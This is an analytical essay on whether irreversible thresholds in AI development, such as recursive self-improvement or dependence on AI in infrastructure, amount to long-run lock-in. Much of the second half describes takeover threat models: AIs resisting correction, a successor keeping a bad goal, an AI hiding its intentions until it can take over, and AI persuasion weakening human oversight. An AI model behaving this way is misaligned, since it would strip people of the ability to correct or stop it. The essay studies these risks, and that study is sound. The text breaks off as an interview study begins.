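# Irreversible thresholds in AI development and whether crossing them amounts to lock-in

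## What "irreversible" and "lock-in" mean

An irreversible threshold in AI development is a level of AI capability, or of reliance on AI, beyond which there is supposedly no way back. Two such claims recur in writing on AI risk. One is that once AI systems begin to build better successors, people will be unable to stop the process or return to the world before it. The other is that once AI runs enough of a society's critical infrastructure, that society will be unable to remove it. Both claims tend to appear alongside the term "lock-in", which in this literature roughly means an event after which the long-run future of civilisation is largely settled. But being unable to reverse a step is different from having the long-run future settled, and arguments for the two are easily confused.

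Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. The usual worry, as outlined in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, 2021), is that a human-level AI repeatedly improves itself, soon far exceeds human ability, and then has an incentive to gather resources and suppress the people who might stop it. Such accounts usually start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023), from the research organisation Forethought, defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure endangers a society, such as power, water, payments, communications and hospitals.

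Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, critically reviews several versions of the claim about dependence on AI. Krook expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy. Kasirzadeh expects smaller harms to accumulate until society collapses irreversibly. Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions slowly ceasing to serve human interests, which Jedlička summarizes as an "effectively irreversible process". The irreversible change is different in each version, and the word "effectively" leaves it unclear how much effort it would take to reverse the process.

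### Undoing an event and restoring a state

Calling a step irreversible may mean that nobody can undo the step itself, that nobody can restore the state of affairs before it, or that it has narrowed the range of outcomes still likely in the long run. Even in ordinary cases, some of these can be true while others are false.

Taken strictly, nobody can undo any event, since the past is fixed. What people usually have in mind is cancelling an event's effects. *Metis AI* (2026) uses "irreversibility" in this sense for digital actions whose legal, financial or institutional consequences spread through human systems and are beyond recall, and gives the example of a single keystroke that executes a $500 million algorithmic trade. The firm could place the opposite trade a minute later and hold the same shares as before. It would not get back what it had lost in between, and other traders would already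 have acted on what they saw. (Economists have long argued that this kind of irreversibility makes it valuable to wait for more information.)

Restoring an earlier state is different from undoing the step that changed it, and is sometimes easier. Nobody could undo the destruction of Warsaw's Old Town in the Second World War, but Poles rebuilt it. In other cases restoration is much harder. An engineer can switch off an AI system in a moment, but the skills people lost while relying on it may take a generation to return.

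*The enrichment paradox* (2026) puts that last case into a mathematical model. In the model, the amount of a skill that survives is one of the factors multiplied together to give the speed of relearning, so recovery is very slow when little is left. Suppose, for illustration, that a profession can increase its skill by 10% a year. It needs about seven years to recover from half the old level and 48 years from 1%, but it never recovers from zero, because 10% of zero is zero. On this model, a civilisation that has handed a capability wholly to AI, and then loses the AI, cannot regain the capability through policy alone. The paper acknowledges that existing evidence supports the model's rates of skill decay but not yet its predicted thresholds. The result also depends on the assumption that people can learn only from surviving practitioners. Warsaw's builders worked from old paintings and pre-war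 drawings, and a good record of how people once did a job might serve the same purpose.

A claim that nobody can restore an earlier state is incomplete unless it specifies who would try, how much they could sacrifice, and how long they would have.

### The timescale of irreversibility

Some of the changes that climate scientists study do reverse themselves, but very slowly. *AR6 SYR Annex I*, the glossary to a synthesis report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), therefore defines "irreversible" relative to a timescale. A disturbed state of a system is irreversible on a given timescale if recovery through natural processes takes substantially longer than the timescale of interest. If a glacier would need two thousand years to regrow, its loss is irreversible for a planner who looks a century ahead, but not for a geologist who studies much longer periods.

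Environmental researchers often use "irreversible" without defining it. For *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) screened the full text of 996 articles and found 91 that used the terms substantively, of which 74.7% gave no definition. Some articles applied the word to changes, and others to the points at which changes happen, their consequences, or the states they lead to. The review distinguishes a "relative" use, in which a change is irreversible on a timescale that matters to people, from a "categorical" one, in which reversal is technically or even conceptually impossible, as with the extinction of a species. It also reports that two influential studies of climate tipping points separate a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000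 years, so a change that is irreversible on the political horizon can be reversible on the ethical one.

Nobody appears to have done a similar count for writing on AI, but the versions of the dependence claim above suggest that one would find a similar mixture. Most AI claims are relative in Buhr and colleagues' sense. For example, someone who predicts that a country will be unable to remove AI from its electricity grid means that removal would take decades and cost too much, not that it would be physically impossible, since grids ran without AI for a century.

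The climate definition's reference to natural processes does not carry over to AI. An ice sheet can regrow naturally, but a society has no comparable tendency to return to an earlier condition, so people have to restore it. For AI, it is more useful to call a change irreversible if given actors cannot restore the earlier state within a given time, with bearable expense and disruption. For example, a hospital's technical staff may be unable to do without an AI system overnight, while the government that funds the hospital may be able to replace it over ten years. Someone who calls the change irreversible for the staff and someone who calls it reversible for the government do not disagree about the facts.

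### Definitions of lock-in

Lock-in concerns only the long run, and writers disagree about what it is. One tradition ties it to what people are able to do. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) classifies existential catastrophes, events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, by which aspects of the future get locked in. The result might be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation held in a terrible form. For Ord, lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change".

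Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in in terms of uncertainty rather than anyone's ability to change the outcome. On their definition, a feature of humanity's long-run future is locked in at some time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out, and afterwards a much smaller set of possibilities has more than a trivial probability. Suppose ten constitutions each have a one-in-ten chance of governing the world in the far future, until a war ends and one of them has a 95% chance from then on. The end of the war was a lock-in event, even if somebody keeps the power to amend that constitution.

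The uncertainty in this definition is that of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one, not that of an actual forecaster, who might become less uncertain just by reading more. For the imaginary observer, only effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather or the exact DNA of future people, remain a matter of chance. Lock-in therefore requires a future that was open to begin with. If every surviving civilisation ends up with the same values, because moral reflection or evolutionary pressure drives it there, then the observer was never uncertain about those values and no event can lock them in.

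The three authors are most concerned with global value lock-in. This is a shift from a state in which powerful actors might come to adopt many different values to one in which they all hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The authors require the lock-in to last at least millions of years and to have a substantial effect on the value of the future, but it need not be permanent. A regime that lasted a billion years and then fell to an alien civilisation would qualify.

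They reject Ord's definition because applying it requires first saying which entities have which options, and this is difficult when those entities prefer things to stay as they are. Suppose a government builds AI systems to guard a constitution and to want it kept. The guards have the access and the weapons to rewrite it tomorrow. If their options include everything they are physically able to do, the constitution is easy to change and so is not locked in, even if it lasts ten million years. If their options include only what their motives allow, change is impossible, but by that standard any person with a firm resolution is also "unable" to break it, which is not what the word ordinarily means. Defining lock-in by probability avoids the problem, because an observer only has to ask how likely the constitution is to survive.

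Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their probabilistic definition has a weakness. It does not distinguish a society that rashly fixes one person's current best guess in place from one that has thought for a long time and is therefore unlikely to change its mind, but would still listen to a new argument. Both societies have a narrow range of likely futures, yet most people would call only the rash one locked in, or would at least worry only about that one. A definition based on ability handles this pair better, because the reflective society can still change course. The probabilistic definition seems more useful for predicting what will happen, and the ability-based one for judging whether anyone has lost a freedom.

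MacAskill accepts the probabilistic definition as the best available but doubts that the term "lock-in" is worth keeping. He argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the term suggests a state from which society cannot escape. This leaves out what he considers one of the central cases, in which those in power could change society but never do. He thinks that calling any state "locked-in" if it is likely to persist does not work much better, because the result depends on how finely one describes the state. For example, a society that alternates forever between boom and bust never stays in one state, yet its future is confined to a narrow range of possibilities. He also points out that a contest between the United States and China for world leadership might affect the value of the far future even if the winner's form of government later changed completely.

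MacAskill's own term is persistent path-dependence. An effect qualifies if it could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation, and changes, in a predictable direction, how good one should expect the far future to be. Lock-in is then a large amount of persistent path-dependence, with no sharp boundary, since nobody can say exactly when uncertainty becomes "notable" or its reduction "significant". His forecast uses a graded measure, the variance in the value of the future, which he expects to fall by about a third this century. By that measure, a century can take the future a third of the way to being settled, and whether lock-in has "happened" is not a yes-or-no question.

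Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) returns to the term "lock-in" and revises its definition. Under the new definition, civilisation is locked in once it has reached a condition it will almost certainly never leave, or has entered that condition's basin of attraction. A basin of attraction is the region from which a system moves towards a given end, as an object that comes close enough to a planet is pulled in by its gravity. Including the basin answers part of MacAskill's complaint, because a society can be inside it and still changing fast, long before it reaches the final condition.

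Other researchers prefer simpler definitions. Under one working definition, a feature of the world is locked in if it stays the same, within stated error bounds, from one date to a much later one. This is easy to measure and does not require an imaginary observer. But the pyramids of Giza, which have stood for about 4,500 years and constrain the future very little, also qualify, so anyone who uses the definition has to add a list of features that matter. The definition also cannot be applied until the interval has passed, so it is of limited help to people who want to know whether a step they are about to take will lock something in.

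*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies the feedback between language models and their users, and its formal model defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. In the model, a number of people and one AI adviser try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and also consults the AI, which forms its view by combining theirs. People treat the AI's answer as new evidence even though it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The outcome depends on the number of people multiplied by the AI's trust in each person and by each person's trust in the AI. If the product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is more than 1, the group becomes increasingly confident of something false. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 once both levels of trust are above 0.1.

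Even this irreversibility holds only for a population that does not change how much it relies on the machine. The model's equations carry old beliefs forward through a term multiplied by trust at every step. If people lowered their trust far enough and kept it low, that term would shrink towards zero while new measurements kept accumulating, and the false belief would fade. The model assumes an answer to whether a population can make that change.

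### Where irreversibility and lock-in come apart

The table sorts cases by whether they are irreversible and whether they count as lock-in, using the probabilistic definition of lock-in from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman.

| | Long-run future left open | Long-run future settled |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo it | The invention of writing | Human extinction |
| Somebody could undo it | An ordinary law | The rule of someone who could relent but never will |

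Writing is now so widespread that no government or movement could remove it from the world, although Greece lost it for some centuries after about 1200 BC. Its effects were large. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman remark that the people who wrote the Bible influence the present more than people who lived before there was writing. But a world with writing could still have empires or republics, one religion or hundreds, and writing did not obviously narrow the range of likely outcomes. It would also not meet MacAskill's condition that things could easily have gone otherwise, because several peoples invented it independently.

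Extinction is the standard example of a fixed future. Greaves and MacAskill call the non-existence of humanity a "persistent state par excellence", since the chance of humans evolving a second time is tiny. Writing alone four years later, MacAskill puts the chance above 50% that, if humans died out and most other mammals did not, another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. Even if none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos. If he is right, human extinction would rule out future humans but leave fairly open whether anyone else would live here. This is a reason to specify what is locked in and to distrust claims that "the future" is.

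An ordinary law, such as a tax or a speed limit, is reversible and does not affect the long-run future. A parliament can repeal it next year, and few people would expect its effects to be detectable in a thousand years.

The ruler is the most important case for the argument. He holds power over the whole world and could order elections restored. Suppose the imaginary observer, who has seen many such rulers, knows that this one never will. The future then has a narrow range of likely outcomes, even though the ruler could reverse the arrangement. This conclusion depends heavily on his never doing so. As MacAskill notes, a dictator might later give up power or rethink his values, and as long as there is a fair chance of either, the future remains partly open. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a reason why a ruler might do neither. If he suspects that moral arguments would change his preferences,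 he can arrange never to hear them.

Irreversibility is therefore neither sufficient for lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it, as the example of writing shows, nor necessary, as the example of the ruler shows. Other definitions can give different results. Qiu and colleagues' definition includes irreversibility, which makes it necessary. Under Ord's, the verdict on the ruler depends on whether his unused ability to relent counts as an ability to change things.

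Irreversibility is relative to actors. The ruler's eight billion subjects cannot remove him, so his regime is irreversible for them, but he can still reverse it himself. Lock-in entails something weaker than irreversibility. If a feature of the world is very likely to last, then everyone who might change it during that time very probably either cannot or will not. Writers on irreversible thresholds tend to concentrate on people who cannot make the change, while the cases that trouble MacAskill mostly involve people who could but will not.

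If nobody could halt recursive self-improvement, or no government could remove AI from a payments system, that step belongs in the top row of the table. To place it in the right-hand column, one would also have to show that the futures possible after the threshold is crossed are few or much alike.

### How long a locked-in state has to last

The requirement that an arrangement be "very likely to persist for a very long time" is more demanding than it sounds, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose each year there is a fixed chance *p* that something reverses the arrangement. The chance that it survives *t* years is (1 − *p*)ᵗ. Its half-life, the time after which it has an even chance of having ended, is ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − *p*), or about 0.69 ÷ *p* when *p* is small.

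| Chance of reversal each year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 250 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 8% | practically nil |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 78% | practically nil |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 98% | practically nil |
| 7 in 10 million | about 1 million years | 99.98% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million years | over 99.99% | 90% |

An arrangement with a 1% chance of being reversed each year has a half-life of about 69 years, less than a long human life, though most people would consider it remarkably stable. For a half-life of a million years, the yearly chance of reversal can be no more than about 7 in 10 million. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use "very stable" to mean a very high probability of persisting, so even a 50% chance of lasting a million years falls short. For a 90% chance, the yearly chance of reversal can be no more than about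 1 in 10 million.

The third column implies that no human institution is old enough for its age alone to show the stability that lock-in needs. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to have influenced the very long run, because the liberal values in their constitution have lasted, in modified form, for over 250 years. If the yearly chance of reversal were 1%, those values would have had only an 8% chance of lasting 250 years, so their survival is decent evidence against a rate that high. But it hardly distinguishes a rate of 0.1% from one of 1 in 10 million, since survival would be unsurprising at either. The case for such stability therefore has to rest on a mechanism, usually that AGI could hold an institution's goals fixed and enforce them.

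Greaves and MacAskill define a persistent state as a set of conditions such that, once the world is in it, the expected time it remains there is extremely long. A state can meet this definition and still probably end soon. A regime with a 99.9% chance of falling within ten years and a 0.1% chance of lasting ten billion has an expected duration of about ten million years, though it will almost certainly be gone within a decade. The average may matter to someone deciding where to direct effort, but it does not support the claim that a threshold settles the future, because that claim is about what is likely.

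The yearly chance of reversal has to include causes that nobody chooses. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events". There are two types, because an action stops making a difference if the world leaves the state it brought about, or if the world would have entered that state by then anyway. The two chances add. If a good constitution has a 1% chance each year of collapsing, and a world without it has a 1% chance each year of adopting it, then the difference made by adopting it today has a half-life of about 34 years, half as long as if only collapse were possible. This is why MacAskill's first condition, that things could easily have gone otherwise, also matters for duration. If humanity would have crossed an AI threshold ten years later anyway, crossing it now makes a difference for ten years, unless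 the way it is crossed has lasting effects of its own.

If the yearly chance of reversal stays constant and above zero, however small, reversal is certain eventually. It is no longer certain if the chance falls fast enough, which could happen if those in charge use each period of security to gain a longer one. MacAskill imagines leaders who are very likely to hold power for 10 years, and who use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls the point at which this becomes self-sustaining "lock-in escape velocity". In a hypothetical case where the chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling.

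This affects the meaning of "point of no return", the moment after which nobody can prevent an outcome. In MacAskill's example, that moment, or something close to it, can arrive while the leaders' hold on power still looks temporary and the technology that will make it permanent doesn't yet exist. An observer looking only for permanent institutions would find none. The example assumes that the risks shrink over time, but past rulers also used their time in office to strengthen their position, and none did much better than the first row of the table.

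### Lock-in in economics

Economists used "lock-in" before writers on the long-run future did, and they meant something much weaker. In a 1985 article on the QWERTY keyboard, Paul David argued that typewriters had settled on an inferior layout because of early accidents. Typists trained on the keyboards that offices owned, and offices bought the keyboards that typists knew, so each new user made the layout cheaper for the next. Typists also could not easily transfer their skill to another layout, a problem David called the "quasi-irreversibility" of investment.

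In W. Brian Arthur's 1989 model of this mechanism, two technologies compete, and each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Suppose half of all buyers get a benefit of 10 from technology A and 8 from B, the other half get the reverse, and everyone gets an extra 0.1 for each person who has already bought the same technology. Buyers arrive in random order. At first they all choose their favourite, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random. But once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, its extra benefit exceeds B's by more than 2, so even buyers who prefer B choose A. From then on A's lead can only grow. One of the two technologies is certain to gain a lead of that size, after 441 buyers on average, and which one does depends on the order in which buyers arrive.

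*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies the same idea to AI. It adapts Arthur's equation so that the benefit of handing work to AI is *P*(*n*) ÷ *C* + *r* × *n*, where *n* is the number of adopters, *P* the quality of the results, *C* the effort they take, and *r* the gain from doing as others do. Unlike in Arthur's version, *P* falls as *n* rises, because errors spread undetected and people lose the ability to check. Another adopter therefore makes AI more attractive only while *r* is larger than the resulting loss of quality per unit of effort. Past that point the incentive to join weakens, but people may not go back if the skills that the alternative requires have decayed, making it worse too.

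Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the QWERTY story in 1990. The best-known evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was faster came from a United States Navy study in the 1940s. They found that the study was badly designed and that August Dvorak himself seemed to have been involved in it. A government test in the 1950s had found no advantage in retraining typists. They also argued that if a rival were much better, somebody could make money by helping people switch, so a standard's survival may only show that the gain from switching is small. Both sides agree that QWERTY persisted but disagree about whether anyone was trapped.

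That disagreement matters for AI in infrastructure. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, defines lock-in as a stricter form of path dependence in which a past choice makes the alternatives effectively inaccessible. But its example of infrastructure lock-in is long-lived, expensive assets that are costly to change once they are in place, which is a much weaker condition. The IPCC glossary's definition is weaker still. It counts a system as locked in if past developments determine or constrain its future, which is true of nearly every system. An electricity company that keeps its AI because replacing it would cost more than it is worth meets the economists' definition, but on Liebowitz and Margolis's view the company may have no problem.

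Economic lock-in can also end. In Arthur's model, a new technology can displace A if it is better by some finite amount, enough to outweigh the advantage A gets from its existing users. QWERTY has lasted about 150 years under these conditions and may last a good while longer. Economic lock-in would become lock-in in the long-run sense only if no sufficiently attractive rival ever appeared again, or if someone could keep such rivals out.

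## The view that self-improving AI is a point of no return

People who call recursive self-improvement a point of no return think that if it starts with something wrong, nobody will be able to correct it later. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, states that if humanity loses control of AI systems during an intelligence explosion, humanity will not be able to regain it.

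### From Good's machine to a population of AIs

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that a machine with human abilities would soon overtake people. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, explained how this could happen. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

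Good attached a condition to this, that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes the condition in full. *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reports that Good even thought the "survival of man" depended on building such a machine. In his version, people would stop inventing because they no longer had to.

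*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) quotes the same passage but stops before the condition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has spent much of his career arguing that a docile machine is very hard to build. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson on whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, an idea nicknamed "foom", and a book by the two collects the exchange. The 2013 paper examines whether an AI that uses its increased ability to improve itself further would gain enough from doing so to keep accelerating. It mostly considers one system that rewrites its own software and acquires more hardware, though it also mentions a "global population of AIs" improving together.

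That population is central to a more recent version of the idea. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define an "intelligence recursion" as fully autonomous AI research in which many AIs collectively design the next generation. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.) They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the pace of a human, which would match the raw effort of a million researchers. Their argument needs far less, because even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

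Controlling a population of AIs is a different problem from controlling a single program, which an engineer might hope to inspect once and approve. Hendrycks and colleagues compare managing a recursion to steering a large institution that can drift from its mission, where any fixed set of safeguards goes out of date as the AIs change. They also point out that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages at large scale without risking disaster. They expect that a "full-throttle" recursion started with the best existing safeguards would lead to loss of control by default.

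### The argument in five steps

No single author sets out the whole argument in quite this form, but it can be assembled from their work.

1. AI systems take over AI research. Good asserts this of a machine that surpasses people at everything, and Hendrycks and colleagues of a population of AI researchers. The step assumes that AI can do all of the work, including deciding which ideas are worth pursuing, and that shortages of chips or data do not hold it back. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a small trial. From one general prompt, an AI available to ordinary users trained a small language model from scratch, and when he asked for improvements it made some. The new model was far weaker than the one that built it, so the trial is evidence that AI can carry out the steps of building a model, but not that it can design a better one than itself.

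2. Progress outruns human checking. Hendrycks and colleagues assert this even for a tenfold speed-up. They assume that developers will not wait for the people doing the checking, and that AI tools will not speed up the checking enough to keep pace. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, adds that people might keep the job of approving each step without exercising any judgment. Judges already tend to defer to simple software that rates defendants as high-risk. An approver here would have to overrule a superhuman AI that was making the case for an even more capable one.

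3. Flaws in one generation pass to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues say that controlling a recursion requires controlling its initial step, and that present safeguards have only limited reliability. Yudkowsky gives a reason why a bad goal might persist: an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible will not redesign itself to want something else, because that would lead to fewer paperclips. This assumes that the AI has a stable goal and knows how to give it to a successor, which is what its human designers failed to do. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), raises the opposite possibility, that successors will differ internally from the AI that people studied. The old flaw might then disappear, but new ones could arise that nobody had tested for.

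4. The resulting systems can resist correction. Yudkowsky observes that uranium does not push a control rod back out of a reactor, whereas an AI pursuing a goal has reason to get round whatever obstructs it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that people might be no more able to contain such an AI than three-year-olds could contain an adult. The step assumes both that the AI's goals conflict with being corrected and that greater intelligence gives it enough power to win.

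5. A failure therefore allows no second try. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay that Yudkowsky first posted in 2022, puts this most strongly. It argues that people must get alignment (making an AI's goals fit human intentions) right on the "first critical try", because failure at a dangerous level of intelligence kills everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues say more cautiously that there "may be only one chance", since people who lost control could not go back to a safer configuration. Both versions assume that the failure is total, or at least that the survivors never regain the means to undo it.

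Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument a chance of about 33%. That is far too low to show that self-improvement is irreversible, but a one-in-three chance of human extinction would be reason enough not to start.

### From fast to uncontrolled

Yudkowsky argues that if an AI can grow in ability on a timescale that seems fast to humans, strategies that rely on people reacting to AIs and restraining them will probably fail in the long run. He adds that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI "can end up mostly determining the final outcomes" for intelligent life from Earth.

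The argument moves from "fast" to "uncontrolled" between steps 2 and 4. Yudkowsky's paper describes a process that was fast but controlled. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Its intensity doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes, so it doubled 14 times and grew more than 16,000-fold. Yudkowsky notes that the intensity of a slightly more reactive reactor would have doubled every tenth of a second. It would have grown as much in 1.4 seconds, before anyone could have pushed a control rod back in.

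Fermi also understood his materials well enough to calculate beforehand that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody understands machine intelligence nearly as well. He offers the pile as an illustration and says he does not mean to argue by analogy.

A recursion that fits ten years of progress into one is much closer to Fermi's pile than to the one that doubles every tenth of a second. Developers would have time to intervene, for instance by testing each new generation for a month before it began work on the next, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that they would use it. They argue that a state that fears falling behind a rival might accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who said before the first atomic test that a three-in-a-million chance of igniting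 the atmosphere would be acceptable. The claim that a fast recursion would be uncontrolled therefore depends on the political assumption that nobody will pause it.

The policy that Hendrycks and colleagues propose implies that the point of no return should come some time after a recursion starts. They expect rival states to deter one another from a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like one, with anything from cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and describe such sabotage as relatively easy. As long as a rival can disable a recursion from outside, people can still stop it, although not necessarily the people who began it.

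### From uncontrolled to permanent

A loss of control over AI would be permanent only if something prevented people from regaining it. Extinction would do so, and Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that learning from failure is by definition impossible after an existential catastrophe. If people survive, the move from step 4 to step 5 needs more support. The AIs would have to defeat every human attempt to regain control, and their goals would have to stay much the same for as long as the outcome was supposed to last.

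If an AI preserves its goals, as Yudkowsky argues, this would provide some of that stability, but for good goals as well as bad ones. He says that an AI built with "nice" preferences would not throw them away, and that a rapid takeoff is not necessarily bad or good. He associates it with a wider range of outcomes, which depend on what people do beforehand.

The main reply to "no second try" is that people will get plenty of practice. In the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher argues that AI systems will gain ability and responsibility gradually, as an employee might rise from intern to manager. The researcher expects any hidden aims to cause visible, increasingly large failures well before a system could kill everyone. If things end badly, in the researcher's view, humanity will have had "many shots and missed them all".

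*A Closer Look at Before and After* answers this with an imaginary colleague, Bob. Suppose you are considering making Bob dictator of your country, and you first test him as mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the real job, so he has a strong reason to behave well whatever he intends. An AI that cannot yet take over is in a similar position, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could. The researcher replies that a model would have to hide its intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else, and then wait for some later model to act on them. This is a good reason to expect some warning, but people would still have to act on it for it to help.

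This dispute is about how likely the fatal failure is. The researcher accepts that AI systems running throughout the world's infrastructure could perhaps cause human extinction if they all suddenly turned malicious. Early failures would let people learn before the critical try, but that try still could not be repeated.

According to a review in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. Permanence depends most directly on whether the overthrow would succeed. If an AI tried to take over and failed, people would have survived the kind of mistake that is supposed to allow no second try.

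### The last piece of alignment work

One popular plan for keeping self-improvement safe is to automate alignment research, so that AI systems align their successors when people can no longer follow the work. Conitzer thinks fully automating this research is close to a contradiction in terms. Building the AI that will take over the research is itself alignment work, and if people play no further part, it is "the last bit of alignment work we do". After that, the combined system they have started is either aligned with humanity or not, and any later corrections come from the system itself.

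Conitzer allows one exception. If the system could faithfully simulate people and consult them, that would arguably count as further human input. But nobody can do this now, and an imperfect simulation would rely on a learned model of what people are like. An AI that people had tried to align would probably already contain such a model, so any mistakes in it would be part of the original problem.

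The argument depends on people playing "no further part". If the system stopped every month and people could still change its direction, alignment work would continue and the handover would not be final. Conitzer answers that in a recursion that really took off, people might be unable to judge what direction it should take, because events moved too fast or the questions were too complex. He calls relying on automated alignment a "Hail Mary", though he considers it better than nothing if people are going to start self-improvement anyway.

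How complex the questions would be depends on what self-improvement produces. In October 2026 Conitzer attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where his working group tried to list the conditions under which starting it would make sense. Members suggested everything from better cybersecurity to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that they were imagining different outcomes. The process might fizzle out. If it did not, he distinguishes three levels of what might follow:

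- At the first level, AI is a "supercharged" version of what exists today. It hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily, but affects the physical world only through the kinds of interface that already exist.
- At the second, it acts in the physical world on its own, perhaps running robot factories and building new ones, but still reasons in terms that people can understand.
- At the third, it conceives of the world so differently that people cannot understand what it is doing, even if it wants their opinion. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or to Turkey.

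Mistakes seem to get harder to correct with each level. After an attack by a supercharged hacker, people might disconnect networks and rebuild them from backups, at great expense. An AI with its own factories would not depend on people to keep it running. If people could not understand what an AI was doing, they might not know whether there was a mistake to correct. Conitzer does not claim to know which level is likely, and doubts that anyone has thought about it enough to say. He notes that the outcome expected in an Anthropic post on self-improvement is much milder, with most people's lives still moving at the pace of things like elections and long-term drug studies. His case rests on our not knowing what will happen, which assumes much less than *AGI Ruin*'s near-certainty of disaster but is enough to support his conclusion that nobody can yet call self-improvement safe.

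### A point of no return before any takeover

People could lose the ability to prevent an AI takeover years before any AI holds political power. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), defines the point of no return as the day when people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. His immediate concern was career planning, since someone starting a six-year doctorate to work on AI safety needs to know when such work will stop making a difference.

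Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gives three examples, and AI does not rule in any of them. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and competitors who do not believe in the danger will soon release their own. In the second, weaker AIs are making so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing development or keeping AI out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that no government or company will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds that influence might fade over several years instead of vanishing in a day, and that the decline may already have begun.

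Like irreversibility, a point of no return depends on who is acting. Kokotajlo defines it in terms of people working to reduce AI risk. A government with the power to close data centres might still be able to act after those people had lost their influence.

A further objection to examples that depend on politics is that political opposition, unlike a physical barrier, can weaken because people change their minds. An accident or mass unemployment could bring to power a government determined to stop what its predecessor had allowed. Public attention can also shift quickly. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Conitzer notes that Coxon's post went viral and brought the question to a broader audience.

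Defenders of the idea can answer that political will might return too late, or that a society might become so dependent on AI, or so manipulated by it, that no independent will remained. Kokotajlo's persuasion example describes the second possibility. It is the hardest of the three to dismiss by saying that people can change their minds, because persuasion of this kind damages their ability to do so. His example of profitable AI is easier to reverse. That kind of opposition would be a real point of no return only if it lasted until the AIs themselves could prevent a change of course.

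### What AI researchers say

The best evidence on how AI researchers see these steps comes from interviews in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

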